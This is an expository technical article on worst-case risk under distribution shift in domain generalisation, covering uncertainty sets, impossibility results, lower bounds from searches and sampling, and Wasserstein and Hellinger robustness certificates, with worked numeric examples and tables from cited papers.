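# Worst-case risk bounds for domain generalisation under distribution shift

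## What is worst-case risk on an unseen domain?

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning concerned with models that must work on data from a place, device or population absent from their training. For example, a hospital may adopt a diagnostic model developed at another hospital, or a conservation team may run a species classifier on pictures from a newly installed camera. The developer can measure how often the model errs on existing data, but the user wants to know how often it will err on the new data. To make this question precise, analysts define worst-case risk as the highest average loss the model could have on any one of the new data sources they treat as possible.

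This problem is common in medicine. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, note that a scoring function from one research centre can do much worse at another, partly because laboratories use different collection methods and batches of chemicals, and partly because populations differ in diet, environmental exposure and genes. Researchers call this the Harvard-Stanford problem, in which Harvard's model can have a higher error on Stanford's patients than Stanford's own model, and vice versa. This does little harm as long as each centre uses its own model, but rural clinics often have too little data to train one and must borrow one from elsewhere.

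### Domains, risk and the uncertainty set

A domain is a joint probability distribution P over inputs x and labels y. For a hospital, x might be a patient's laboratory results and vital signs, and y the correct diagnosis. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, each camera trap is a separate domain. A source domain supplies training data, and a target domain is one where the model will be used but that supplied none of its training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions.

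A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model h on a domain P is its expected loss there:

R(h; P) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) distributed according to P.

With 0-1 loss, risk is just the error rate. The uncertainty set U is the set of target domains that an analysis treats as possible, and the worst-case risk of h over U is

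sup R(h; P), taken over all P in U.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the same quantity as a maximum over all environments, their word for domains. They initially include hypothetical environments, even one in which someone has switched off the Sun, then narrow the set considerably. Every analysis narrows the set somehow, and a worst-case risk has no definite meaning unless the uncertainty set is stated. Worst-case risk is also defined for one particular model. The lowest worst-case risk over all models is a different quantity, the minimax risk.

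Strict domain generalisation gives the learner no target data, whereas domain adaptation gives it some target examples, often without labels. In their survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two problems by this access to target data and consider generalisation harder and more realistic.

### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give a hospital example of each. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, as when a model developed on younger patients is applied to older ones. Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, as when a revised treatment protocol changes the outcomes for patients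 with the same features. Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same, as when a disease's prevalence changes but its symptoms do not. In a less familiar fourth case, P(y) stays the same while P(x|y) changes, for instance because new imaging equipment renders the same pathology differently.

Real shifts seldom belong to only one of these types. Butler and colleagues consider mixtures more common than not in healthcare, and they open with a fictional case that shows why the type matters. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings for the same patient. Investigators notice that the input distribution has changed and reweight the training data to resemble the new patients, which is the standard correction for covariate shift. Performance barely improves, because the right remedy was to calibrate the measurements.

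### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

If the uncertainty set contains every distribution, every classifier has a worst-case 0-1 risk of 1. For any classifier h and any input x₀, the set includes a domain in which every case is x₀ and the correct label is never h(x₀), so h is always wrong on that domain. No amount of source data can lower this worst-case risk, and because it is the same for every classifier, it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

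That domain is artificial, but Dwork and colleagues make the same point with realistic ones. If the observed populations are all identical and a new one differs markedly from them, even observing many of them gives little reason to expect success on the new one. They conclude that an absolute guarantee is impossible without assumptions that relate the populations, so they settle for a relative one. Their learner must do nearly as well on any target as the worst hypothesis still consistent with the sources. If the sources are uninformative, that hypothesis may be very bad, and the guarantee is then correspondingly weak.

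Covariate shift, the assumption that P(y|x) is the same everywhere, is not enough to determine a model's risk on a target with inputs that the sources lack. The risk is the model's error rate at each input, averaged over the target's inputs, and source data can in principle supply those error rates only for inputs that the sources contain. Chen and Xia (2026) explain in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a distribution determines its conditional probabilities only up to sets of inputs to which it assigns probability zero. Where the target puts weight on such a set, the average of the source's conditional probabilities over the target's inputs can take any value. For example, if every source hospital treats only adults, the hospitals' records do not determine how symptoms relate to diagnosis in children, and more adult records do not help.

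Nor do unlabelled examples from the target remove the need for assumptions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and examined three assumptions:

- the input distributions of source and target are similar;
- some classifier in the class under consideration has low error on both domains;
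- covariate shift holds, so that P(y|x) is the same in both.

Ben David and colleagues proved that if either of the first two assumptions is missing, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) summarises the results as showing that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions and is redundant when both hold. Ben David and colleagues also found pairs of tasks that look identical in all the data the learner receives, but where reweighting the source examples greatly improves the result in one task and makes it much worse in the other.

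These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee in advance, so they are consistent with the fact that models often carry over to new domains. A guarantee requires an assumption about how domains may differ. That assumption has to come at least partly from outside the source data, for example from knowledge of the equipment, the patients or how the records were collected. The analyst expresses it as the uncertainty set.

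### An example with colour and shape

An example small enough to work by hand shows how much this choice matters. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it as a task with coloured images of handwritten digits, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced it to two bits of input. The two labels are equally common, and each object has a shape and a colour. Shape indicates the correct label in 75% of cases in every domain. Colour indicates it in a fraction *a* of cases, where *a* varies between domains and is 0.9 and 0.8 in the two source domains.

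The shape rule predicts from shape alone and has a risk of 0.25 in every domain. The colour rule predicts from colour alone and has a risk of 1 − a, which is 0.10 in the first source and 0.20 in the second. The colour rule has the lower risk on both sources, and ordinary training will find it. Kamath and colleagues calculated the predictor that minimises squared error over these two sources. Its numerical output depends on both features, but colour alone determines the label it predicts.

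The worst-case risks depend on how far a may move:

| Colour agreement a may lie between | Colour rule | Shape rule | Lower worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Colour |
| 0.75 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Tie |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Shape |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Shape |

The ranking reverses at a = 0.75, five percentage points below the agreement in the second source. The rules and the training data are the same in every row of the table. An analyst who thinks new domains will resemble mixtures of the old ones should choose colour, because its risk on a mixture is the weighted average of its risks on the parts and so cannot exceed 0.20. Shape is the better choice for an analyst who thinks agreement could drop to one half. We cannot tell which analyst is right from two sources with agreement of 0.9 and 0.8.

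Risk can be much higher outside the range of the source domains. Kamath and colleagues report that at a = 0.1, the trained predictor picks the wrong label 90% of the time. Its loss there, measured as half the squared error, is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the best predictor that uses only shape and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero. The definition of worst-case risk uses a supremum rather than a maximum because there may be no single worst domain. In their example, a can take any value strictly between 0 and 1, so the colour rule's risk gets arbitrarily close to 1 but doesn't reach it in any domain.

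Shape has the lower worst-case risk here only because the uncertainty set fixes the shape rule's risk at 0.25. If poor lighting at a new site could cut the reliability of shape to 60%, while colour agreement stayed between 0.8 and 0.9, the worst-case risks would be 0.40 for shape and 0.20 for colour. The sources give some evidence that shape is the more stable feature, since the shape rule has the same error in both, while the colour rule's error doubles from one to the other. Arjovsky and colleagues built a training method on this kind of evidence, but it remains a conjecture that whatever was stable across the sources will be stable elsewhere.

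The example keeps P(y) fixed and changes P(x|y), which also changes P(y|x). When an object's shape points to the first label and its colour points to the second, the first label is correct 25% of the time in the source with a = 0.9 and 96% of the time in a domain with a = 0.1. Covariate shift can produce the same fall in agreement between colour and label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version of the coloured digits in which colour is random at first and a biased selection of images then creates the correlation. Colour again matches the label at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, but P(y|x) never changes. A drop in the correlation between one feature and the label is therefore not enough to identify the type of shift.

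A classifier that is robust to unseen domains can also perform well on the sources. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two sources, one target and three classifiers. The first classifier has error rates of 1% and 4% on the sources but 49% on the target, because it relies on a feature that becomes noise there. The second uses only the direct causes of the label and has an error rate of 20% in all three domains. The third uses a consequence of the label whose mechanism is the same in every domain, and its error rates are 3% and 5% on the sources and 4% on the target. Compared with the first classifier, the third is slightly worse on the sources but 45 percentage points better on the target.

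### Average, high-probability and worst-case criteria

Worst-case risk is one of several ways to summarise a model's risks on many domains in a single figure. Suppose that, across all the domains a user might meet, colour agreement is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. The colour rule then has an average risk of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the shape rule. Its risk exceeds 0.36 in one domain out of ten, and its worst-case risk is 0.40. The colour rule is therefore better on average, but the shape rule is better on the other two measures. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) criticises both the average and the worst case, because a model with a good average can still do badly on large groups of domains, while a model built for the worst case tends to be too cautious, since the worst case rarely happens. The paper prefers the middle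 measure, quantile risk, which is the level that risk stays within on a chosen share of domains. Its objection to the worst case is strong when the uncertainty set is wide and its extremes are implausible. But an average or a quantile requires a probability distribution over domains, and a hospital group that plans to expand may have no basis for one. Worst-case risk requires only the set, so it can still be used when people can list the possible changes but cannot say how often each will occur.

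## What does a lower bound on worst-case risk measure?

Calculating a model's worst-case risk is seldom possible, even when the uncertainty set is fixed, because the set usually contains far more domains than anyone can check. A lower bound is easier to get because it requires only one domain. The worst-case risk is the supremum of the model's risk over the set, so it is at least as high as the risk on any member. In the earlier colour-rule example, suppose colour agreement *a* can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. At *a* = 0.55 the rule has a risk of 0.45, so its worst-case risk is at least 0.45. The exact value is 0.50, at *a* = 0.5.

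Finding one domain in the set where the model does badly is enough to prove that the model is fragile. For example, Jalaldoust and colleagues found a target domain, compatible with their assumptions, where one of their classifiers was wrong 90% of the time. But if a search finds no such domain, we learn nothing about the domains it missed. An analyst who tried only a = 0.9 and a = 0.8 would get lower bounds of 0.10 and 0.20, which are both correct but far below 0.50.

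### The chain of bounds

A certificate is an upper bound on worst-case risk, valid under stated assumptions. If Q is the domain that a search has found, the quantities line up as follows:

lower confidence limit for R(h; Q) ≤ R(h; Q) ≤ sup R(h; P) ≤ certificate.

The first inequality holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, because the analyst estimates the risk on Q from a sample. The second holds if Q belongs to the uncertainty set, and the third if the certificate's assumptions are true. The raw estimate of the risk on Q has no fixed position in the chain because sampling error can make it higher than the worst-case risk.

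Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, provides both lower and upper bounds on worst-case risk. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 2/255 of its range. Each image can be changed independently, so the worst domain is the one in which every image has undergone its most damaging change. Their model classified 68.38% of the test images correctly after a standard suite of attacks, so its worst-case error rate on those images is at least 31.6%. A verification program proved that 65.20% of the images would be classified correctly under any allowed change, so the worst-case error rate is at most 34.8%.

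A model trained with a rival method had higher accuracy under attack, at 69.97%, but the program could certify only 59.80%. Its worst-case error rate is therefore between 30.0% and 40.2%. This range overlaps with the first model's, so we can't tell which of the two is more robust. A third model had the highest accuracy under attack, at 72.41%, but the program failed to verify any of the first ten images within its time limit, so this model could be the most robust of the three or the least.

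These papers report accuracy, so an upper bound in their results corresponds to a lower bound on risk, and vice versa. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that an attack gives an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation, and that a stronger attack lowers this bound. The same attack therefore gives a lower bound on risk. A lower bound on accuracy is a certificate, because it gives an upper bound on risk. This certificate can be very pessimistic. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that a verifier with loose approximations fails to certify some inputs that are in fact robust.

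Comparing a lower bound with a certified upper bound can also reveal errors. A valid counterexample inside a certified region contradicts the guarantee, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes. If a lower bound exceeds the certificate for the same model and set, either the sample was unlucky or there is a mistake in the assumptions, the proof or the code.

Three kinds of error can separate a reported lower bound from the highest risk that could really occur:

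| Source of error | Direction in which it pushes the figure |
|---|---|
| Incomplete search | Down |
| Sampling, on a domain chosen in advance | Up or down |
| Sampling, on the worst-looking of several domains | Up, on average |
| Uncertainty set that omits domains that can occur | Down |
| Uncertainty set that includes domains that cannot occur | Up |

### One model or all models

A lower bound on one model's worst-case risk applies only to that model. The minimax risk, which is the lowest worst-case risk that any model can achieve, may be lower. When colour agreement ranges from 0.5 to 1, the colour rule's worst-case risk is at least 0.45, but the shape rule has a risk of 0.25 on every domain in the set, so the minimax risk is at most 0.25. The bound of 0.45 is a reason to reject the colour rule, but it doesn't measure how hard the problem is.

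Bounding the risk of all models is also statistically much harder than estimating the risk of one. An analyst can estimate one model's risk by testing it on held-out examples, but a lower bound on the lowest risk in a class of models must hold for every model in the class at once. In *Are all models wrong?*, Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) proved a limit on such bounds for a single distribution. If the class can fit N examples from the distribution perfectly, any lower bound that is computed from n examples and is valid with probability 1 − δ for every distribution will be above zero with probability at most δ + n²/(2N). With 400 examples, δ = 0.05 and N = 1.6 million, that limit is 10%. A bound that ignored the data and was positive at random 5% of the time would be nearly as informative. Minimax lower bounds for unseen domains therefore depend heavily on assumptions about how the domains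 can differ.

### From errors in a sample to a bound

Suppose an analyst has picked a domain Q, collects 400 fresh labelled examples from it, and finds that the model gets 180 wrong. The observed error rate is 180/400 = 0.45. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this rate is likely to exceed the true risk. For n independent examples with losses between 0 and 1, an average loss R̂ and any t > 0,

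Pr(R̂ − R(h; Q) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

To get a 95% bound, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n) = √(2.996 / 800) ≈ 0.061.

With probability at least 95% over the draw of the sample, then, R̂ − 0.061 is below the true risk. In this sample it is about 0.39. If Q belongs to the uncertainty set, 0.39 is also a 95% lower bound on worst-case risk.

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss between 0 and 1, so it is somewhat conservative. For plain error counts, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 0.41. If the loss has no upper limit, the inequality does not apply, since a few rare mistakes with very large losses could dominate the risk without appearing in the sample.

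The derivation requires no search, so it also works for a real target. Samples of this size are realistic for hospitals: the experiments in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) typically trained models on 1,500 samples from each training hospital and scored them on 400 from a test hospital. If a hospital group labels 400 randomly chosen records at a new site and finds 180 errors, it has a data-informed lower bound of 0.39 on worst-case risk, provided that the site belongs to the uncertainty set. If the site lies outside the set, 0.39 is still a lower bound on the risk at that site, but the set is too narrow for the group's plans. The records must be a random sample of the domain, because 400 consecutive patients from one ward represent only that ward. Without labels, an analyst can sometimes get a bound from how often models disagree, but this requires further assumptions.

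### Picking the worst of several domains

The margin of 0.061 is valid only if the analyst chose the domain without looking at the 400 examples. Suppose the analyst tests ten domains, with 400 examples from each, and reports the one with the highest error rate. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the ten estimates is too high by t or more is at most 10 exp(−2nt²), the sum of the ten separate bounds. Setting this sum to 0.05 gives t = √(ln(200)/800) ≈ 0.081, so if the worst observed rate is 0.45, the lower bound is about 0.37. This margin holds for all ten domains together, so the analyst may pick any of them after seeing the results. The margin grows slowly with the number of domains, and with a thousand domains and the same worst observed rate, the lower bound would be about 0.34.

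The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high unless it is corrected. If a model's true risk is 0.30 on all ten domains, the highest of the ten observed error rates will average about 0.335 with 400 examples per domain and about 0.41 with 40. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in common measures of how unequally a model performs across groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. Measures such as the gap between the best and worst groups overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. These measures showed differences even when the model performed equally well for every group.

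In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) analyse the same problem in commercial experiments, where a company tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best average result. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest true value. Berman and colleagues distinguish the estimate's error relative to the chosen option's true value from its error relative to the best option's true value. The two errors differ by the loss from choosing the wrong option, which for domains is the amount by which the risk on the worst domain exceeds the risk on the chosen one. A valid lower bound on worst-case risk needs a correction only for the error relative to the chosen domain's true risk, because that risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk.

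### Searching and scoring on separate data

Most searches adjust weights, group boundaries or simulated conditions until the model does as badly as possible, so there may be infinitely many candidates rather than a short list. In the extreme case, a search that can select any subset of the 400 examples can select just the 180 errors, giving a risk of 1. If the errors were scattered at random, the search has overfitted to noise in the sample, and the model would do no worse than usual on new examples chosen by the same features.

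Sample splitting fixes this. The analyst divides the data at random, searches one part for a domain, fixes that domain's definition, and scores the model on the other part. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) does this for hidden groups within a dataset. It fits a rule for group membership on the discovery data, freezes the rule, and evaluates it on an untouched split. Since the scoring examples did not influence the choice of domain, the analyst can use the simple margin for one domain, however many candidates the search considered. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) warns that confidence intervals from such a procedure leave out the uncertainty in the search. The lower bound is still valid, because it needs only the risk on the domain that the search found, but the interval does not show whether another search would have found a domain with higher risk.

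Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show the effect of selection in an audit of a language model. The model had to find codes in documents by looking facts up across several tables. The audit compared error rates between types of question, using 80 questions for discovery and 80 for checking. The largest gap, between questions that needed a long chain of lookups and the rest, was 67 percentage points in the discovery half and 48 in the checking half. Of the six gaps that passed both stages, the three largest in discovery all shrank in the checking half, and the three smallest all grew. Selection would produce this pattern, although six related comparisons are limited evidence. The long-chain gap was clearly real, but the discovery figure probably exaggerated it.

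If the analyst has only 400 examples per domain and splitting leaves half of them for scoring, the margin rises from 0.061 to 0.087. For ten listed domains, the union bound on all the data has a slightly smaller margin, 0.081. The two margins are equal at twenty domains, and beyond that splitting gives the smaller one. The margin grows further in a search for small groups, because only the group's own members count towards n. A group that makes up a tenth of 400 held-out examples has 40 members, so an observed error rate of 0.45 supports a lower bound of only about 0.26.

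### Weak searches and false reassurance

A better search for high-risk groups can find a much higher error rate. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and other illnesses, the model's highest error rate was 20%. They then clustered the validation images by visual features and the model's predictions, and scored the resulting 15 groups on separate test images. The highest error rate among these groups was 39%. A strict lower bound would also need to correct for picking the worst of the 15 groups on the test images. Bissoto and colleagues made such a correction in their significance tests, but not in the 95% intervals they give for each group.

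Research on adversarial examples learnt this lesson publicly in 2018. Many groups had proposed defences and reported high accuracy under attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, argued that such figures understate risk, because any attack gives only a lower bound on the damage that the best attack could do. They called the difference "obscurity": the part of the risk that a given attack fails to reveal. When they ran stronger attacks on the same defences, accuracy collapsed:

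| Defence | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning images with a generative model | 75% | below 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | below 1% |
| Removing noise with a neural network | 75% | 0% |

The original tests of the noise-removing network failed because the attackers had built their images to fool the undefended classifier and hoped that these would also fool the defended one. Uesato and colleagues instead attacked the network and the classifier together. The defence that cleaned images involved a long calculation that made gradients vanish. Gradients are the slopes an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel, so they estimated them from the system's outputs on pairs of randomly altered images. By contrast, a model trained on adversarial examples had 47% accuracy under the usual gradient attack, and for only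 0.2% of images did the usual attack fail and the alternative succeed. That is better evidence of robustness than a single failed search, though Uesato and colleagues described it as far from conclusive.

Stronger tools followed, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), it substantially lowered the scores of many models that had seemed reliable. But standard tools can fail too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes newer defences that add dummy classes to a classifier. Standard attacks push the image into a dummy class, which is the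 easiest wrong answer to reach. This does the defence no harm, so the attacks overestimate its robustness.

Uesato and colleagues recommend asking whether the test would have detected failures if they existed. One way to check is to plant known failures. Bissoto and colleagues added artificial lines and hospital tags to X-rays so that the model would learn to rely on them, and their clustering separated all four combinations of the two marks. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits in which one property raised the error rate. With 80 examples in each half, their procedure confirmed a difference of 10 percentage points in only 3.3% of simulations. The difference had to be about 36 points for the procedure to confirm it in 80% of simulations. Finding no failures in an audit of that size is therefore weak evidence against moderate ones.

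### When the uncertainty set is wrong

Better searches and larger samples do not correct a badly chosen uncertainty set. If the set is too wide, the search may report a failure that could never occur. In adversarial research, Uesato and colleagues limit the size of the perturbations so that the correct label stays the same. Without such a limit, a search could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, keep the label "cat", and count the model's correct answer, "dog", as an error.

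Whether a domain is admissible is often less clear. The X-ray group with 61% accuracy consisted mostly of images for which the model predicted an enlarged heart, whether or not the patient had one. A hospital is unlikely to receive only such patients, and the 39% error rate is a lower bound on worst-case risk only if the uncertainty set includes that population. The result also may not hold for a broader description of the group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports that models that do badly on an automatically discovered group often do not do badly on the full set of examples that fit its description.

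The bound still depends on the set even when no search is involved. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the adversarial risk of a family of models, using only the training data. The user specifies which perturbations are possible and can repeat the calculation for several choices. If the only permitted perturbation is no change, the bounds apply to ordinary risk, and enlarging the set never lowers the risk. The bounds are valid for each choice, so they cannot show which set matches the conditions in which people will use the model.

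## How much can risk rise within a fixed distance of the training data?

Analysts often define the uncertainty set as a ball, which contains every distribution within a radius ρ of the source data under a chosen measure of distance. Distributionally robust optimisation, the field that studies these sets, mostly uses them in training, to find the model with the lowest worst-case risk over a ball. Analysts can use the same mathematics to evaluate an existing model by keeping it fixed and computing a certificate for the whole ball. Repeating this for larger radii gives a curve of how much the risk could rise with distance.

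### Wasserstein distance and the dual formula

Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving examples. With squared distance as the cost, it is

W₂(P, Q)² = inf E[‖z − z′‖²],

where the infimum is over all ways of pairing examples z from Q with examples z′ from P. Certificates for classifiers usually put an infinite cost on changing a label, so only the inputs can move. Every distribution in the ball then has the source's class proportions, and a hospital where the disease is more common is infinitely far away.

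Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a certificate on a duality theorem that replaces the search over a whole ball with a simpler one. For a source distribution Q,

sup R(h; P) over the ball = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ² + E[φ(z)] }, with z drawn from Q,

φ(z) = sup over z′ of { ℓ(z′) − γ‖z′ − z‖² }.

The inner maximisation, φ, changes each source example to maximise its loss minus a penalty, which is γ times the squared distance moved. The larger γ is, the less the examples move. The best γ balances the two terms, but every γ gives a valid upper bound, so a poor choice makes the certificate looser but not wrong.

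For example, suppose a source sample has ten patients and the model misclassifies one of them. For the other nine, the squared distance to the nearest input that the model would get wrong is 1 for two patients, 4 for three and 9 for four. If ρ² = 0.6, the total squared movement across the ten patients cannot exceed 6. Moving the two patients at squared distance 1 and one at squared distance 4 uses all of this and causes the most errors, four out of ten, so the worst-case risk is 0.40. The dual formula gives the same answer at γ = 1/4, where γρ² is 0.15 and the average of φ is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/10 = 0.25. At γ = 1/2 it gives 0.50.

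### Cert-DG

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, applied the dual formula to domain generalisation. Their method, Cert-DG, measures distance in the model's representation space, which consists of the numbers that the network computes from an image just before its final layer. The final layer is linear, so the inner maximisation is much easier there than through the whole network. The procedure runs as follows:

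1. Pass the source images through the network and record their representations.
2. For each one, find the nearest representation that the final layer would misclassify. The Wasserstein distance from the source to this set of misclassified points becomes the unit of distance.
3. Choose a radius ρ and a starting value for γ.
4. Move each representation uphill on its loss minus γ times its squared distance from the starting point.
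5. Raise γ if the average squared movement exceeds ρ², lower it if there is budget left, and repeat from step 4.
6. Report γρ² plus the average penalised loss as the certified loss.

This takes about a minute for 1,000 images on a graphics processor. The scaling in step 2 is necessary to compare distances between networks, because doubling all of a network's representations and halving its final weights would change the raw distances without changing any prediction.

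Mehra and colleagues tested models trained with four methods. Wasserstein matching (WM) pulls the source domains together in representation space, G2DM and CDAN do the same using auxiliary networks trained to distinguish the domains, and VREX evens out the losses across sources. In the rotated-digit dataset, the sources were digits at 0° and 15°. In PACS, which has pictures in four styles, the sources were cartoons and sketches, and the targets were art and photographs. In VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, two served as sources. The team made further target domains by adding noise, blur and other corruptions to source images.

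Distance was a poor guide to accuracy. On PACS, the G2DM model's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% on domains at the same normalised distance of 1.2. Art and photographs were at similar distances from the sources, but accuracy on them differed by about 15 percentage points. High accuracy on one target is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy on another at the same distance, which is why Mehra and colleagues report the worst case.

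They also proposed a training method, DR-DG, which repeatedly moves the source representations to a damaging position within a chosen radius and trains the model on them. It keeps the original method's objective alongside this training. The table gives results without DR-DG and with the largest training radius they tried. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that spread probability evenly over the classes would have a loss of 2.30 on the digits and 1.95 on PACS.

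| Method and target | Accuracy | Measured loss | Certified loss | Accuracy, DR-DG | Measured loss, DR-DG | Certified loss, DR-DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM, digits at 30° | 92.1% | 0.26 | 1.87 | 86.9% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| WM, digits at 45° | 65.6% | 1.21 | 3.76 | 54.5% | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| WM, art | 73.2% | 0.82 | 2.63 | 74.2% | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| WM, photographs | 91.6% | 0.35 | 2.14 | 89.4% | 0.48 | 1.27 |
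| G2DM, digits at 30° | 93.9% | 0.24 | 4.54 | 87.9% | 0.39 | 1.48 |
| G2DM, digits at 45° | 70.6% | 1.25 | 7.21 | 60.1% | 1.25 | 2.84 |
| G2DM, art | 75.7% | 1.16 | 11.57 | 70.7% | 1.05 | 8.26 |
| G2DM, photographs | 89.6% | 0.45 | 11.23 | 85.7% | 0.50 | 8.29 |

Without DR-DG, the certified loss is between 3 and 25 times the measured loss. DR-DG lowers the certified loss in every row, but accuracy falls in seven of the eight, by more than 10 points for digits at 45°. Mehra and colleagues attribute WM's lower certified losses to WM minimising the same kind of distance that the certificate uses, so the comparison with G2DM is not neutral.

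None of these certified losses limits the error rate. A model can misclassify a case only if it gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, which makes the loss on that case at least 0.69. A model with an average loss above 0.69 could therefore misclassify every case, and all the certified losses in the table are above 0.69.

### Zero accuracy at distance 1

Cert-DG can also certify the error rate directly, but the way it scales distance then largely determines the result. It defines distance 1 as the distance to a distribution on which the model gets everything wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore zero at distance 1 and beyond for every model, even though the G2DM model had a measured accuracy of at least 75% at distance 1.2.

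The scaling also limits certified accuracy at shorter distances. Suppose we move a quarter of each example's weight to its nearest error. The average squared distance moved is a quarter of the reference value, so the new distribution is at most half a unit away, and the model is wrong on at least a quarter of it. Every model therefore has a certified error rate of at least 25% at distance 1/2.

Mehra and colleagues reply that the gap between certified and measured loss does not make the certificate loose, because damaging distributions do exist within the ball. They add that further assumptions about the target would lower the bound, but it would then cover fewer kinds of shift. They are right that these distributions exist, and a better optimiser would not close the gap. But the distribution at distance 1 puts every example just across the model's decision boundary, and a new camera or a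 new artist seems unlikely to produce it. For someone choosing a model, the more likely problem is that the uncertainty set includes domains that cannot occur.

### A certificate for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid the inner maximisation altogether by using a different distance. The Hellinger distance between distributions with densities p and q is

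H(P, Q) = √(1 − ∫√(pq)).

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. The square root of a density behaves like a vector of length one, and the Hellinger distance depends only on the angle between two such vectors. Weber and colleagues use this geometry to limit how far the expected loss can move when the distribution turns through a given angle. Their certificate requires the mean and variance of the loss on source data, the largest possible loss, and the radius. For the error rate, the variance follows from the mean, so a model with source error rate ε has a worst-case error rate of at most

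ε + 2C√(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε), where C = (1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)),

as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √ε. For a model with a 10% error rate, this gives 20% at a radius of 0.1, 32% at 0.2 and 75% at 0.5.

This bound is exact for the full Hellinger ball. The worst domain contains more of the cases that the model already gets wrong, so we can find it without looking inside the model. But any two models with the same source error rate therefore get the same certificate.

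In the earlier example with colour and shape, the colour rule has an error rate of 0.10 and the shape rule 0.25 in the source where colour agreement is 0.9. A domain where colour agreement has dropped to 0.5 is at a Hellinger distance of about 0.325 from this source, and at that radius the certificate is 0.50 for the colour rule and 0.70 for the shape rule. If only colour can change, the colour rule's risk does reach 0.50, but the shape rule's stays at 0.25. Both certificates are valid because the ball also includes domains where shape is misleading, but an analyst who relied on them in this case would wrongly choose the colour rule.

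The method works on large networks. Weber and colleagues used it to certify EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also certified the language models BERT and DeBERTa on restaurant and business reviews and on sentence pairs. The bounds allow for sampling error and hold with 99% probability. Weber and colleagues describe them as the first informative certificates for unseen domains at ImageNet's scale.

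They then compared the certificates with losses measured on CIFAR-10 and the reviews under 100,000 random changes to the class proportions. The measured losses stayed well below the upper bound, but random draws may miss the worst case, and the ball includes many shifts besides changes in class proportions. The certificate was much closer to the measured error in a test with coloured digits, where a classifier had learnt to rely on colour and the new domains mixed in digits with the colours swapped. This is close to the worst case that the formula allows, because the classifier fails on the swapped digits. If it were always right on the original digits and always wrong on the swapped ones, the certificate would equal its error rate.

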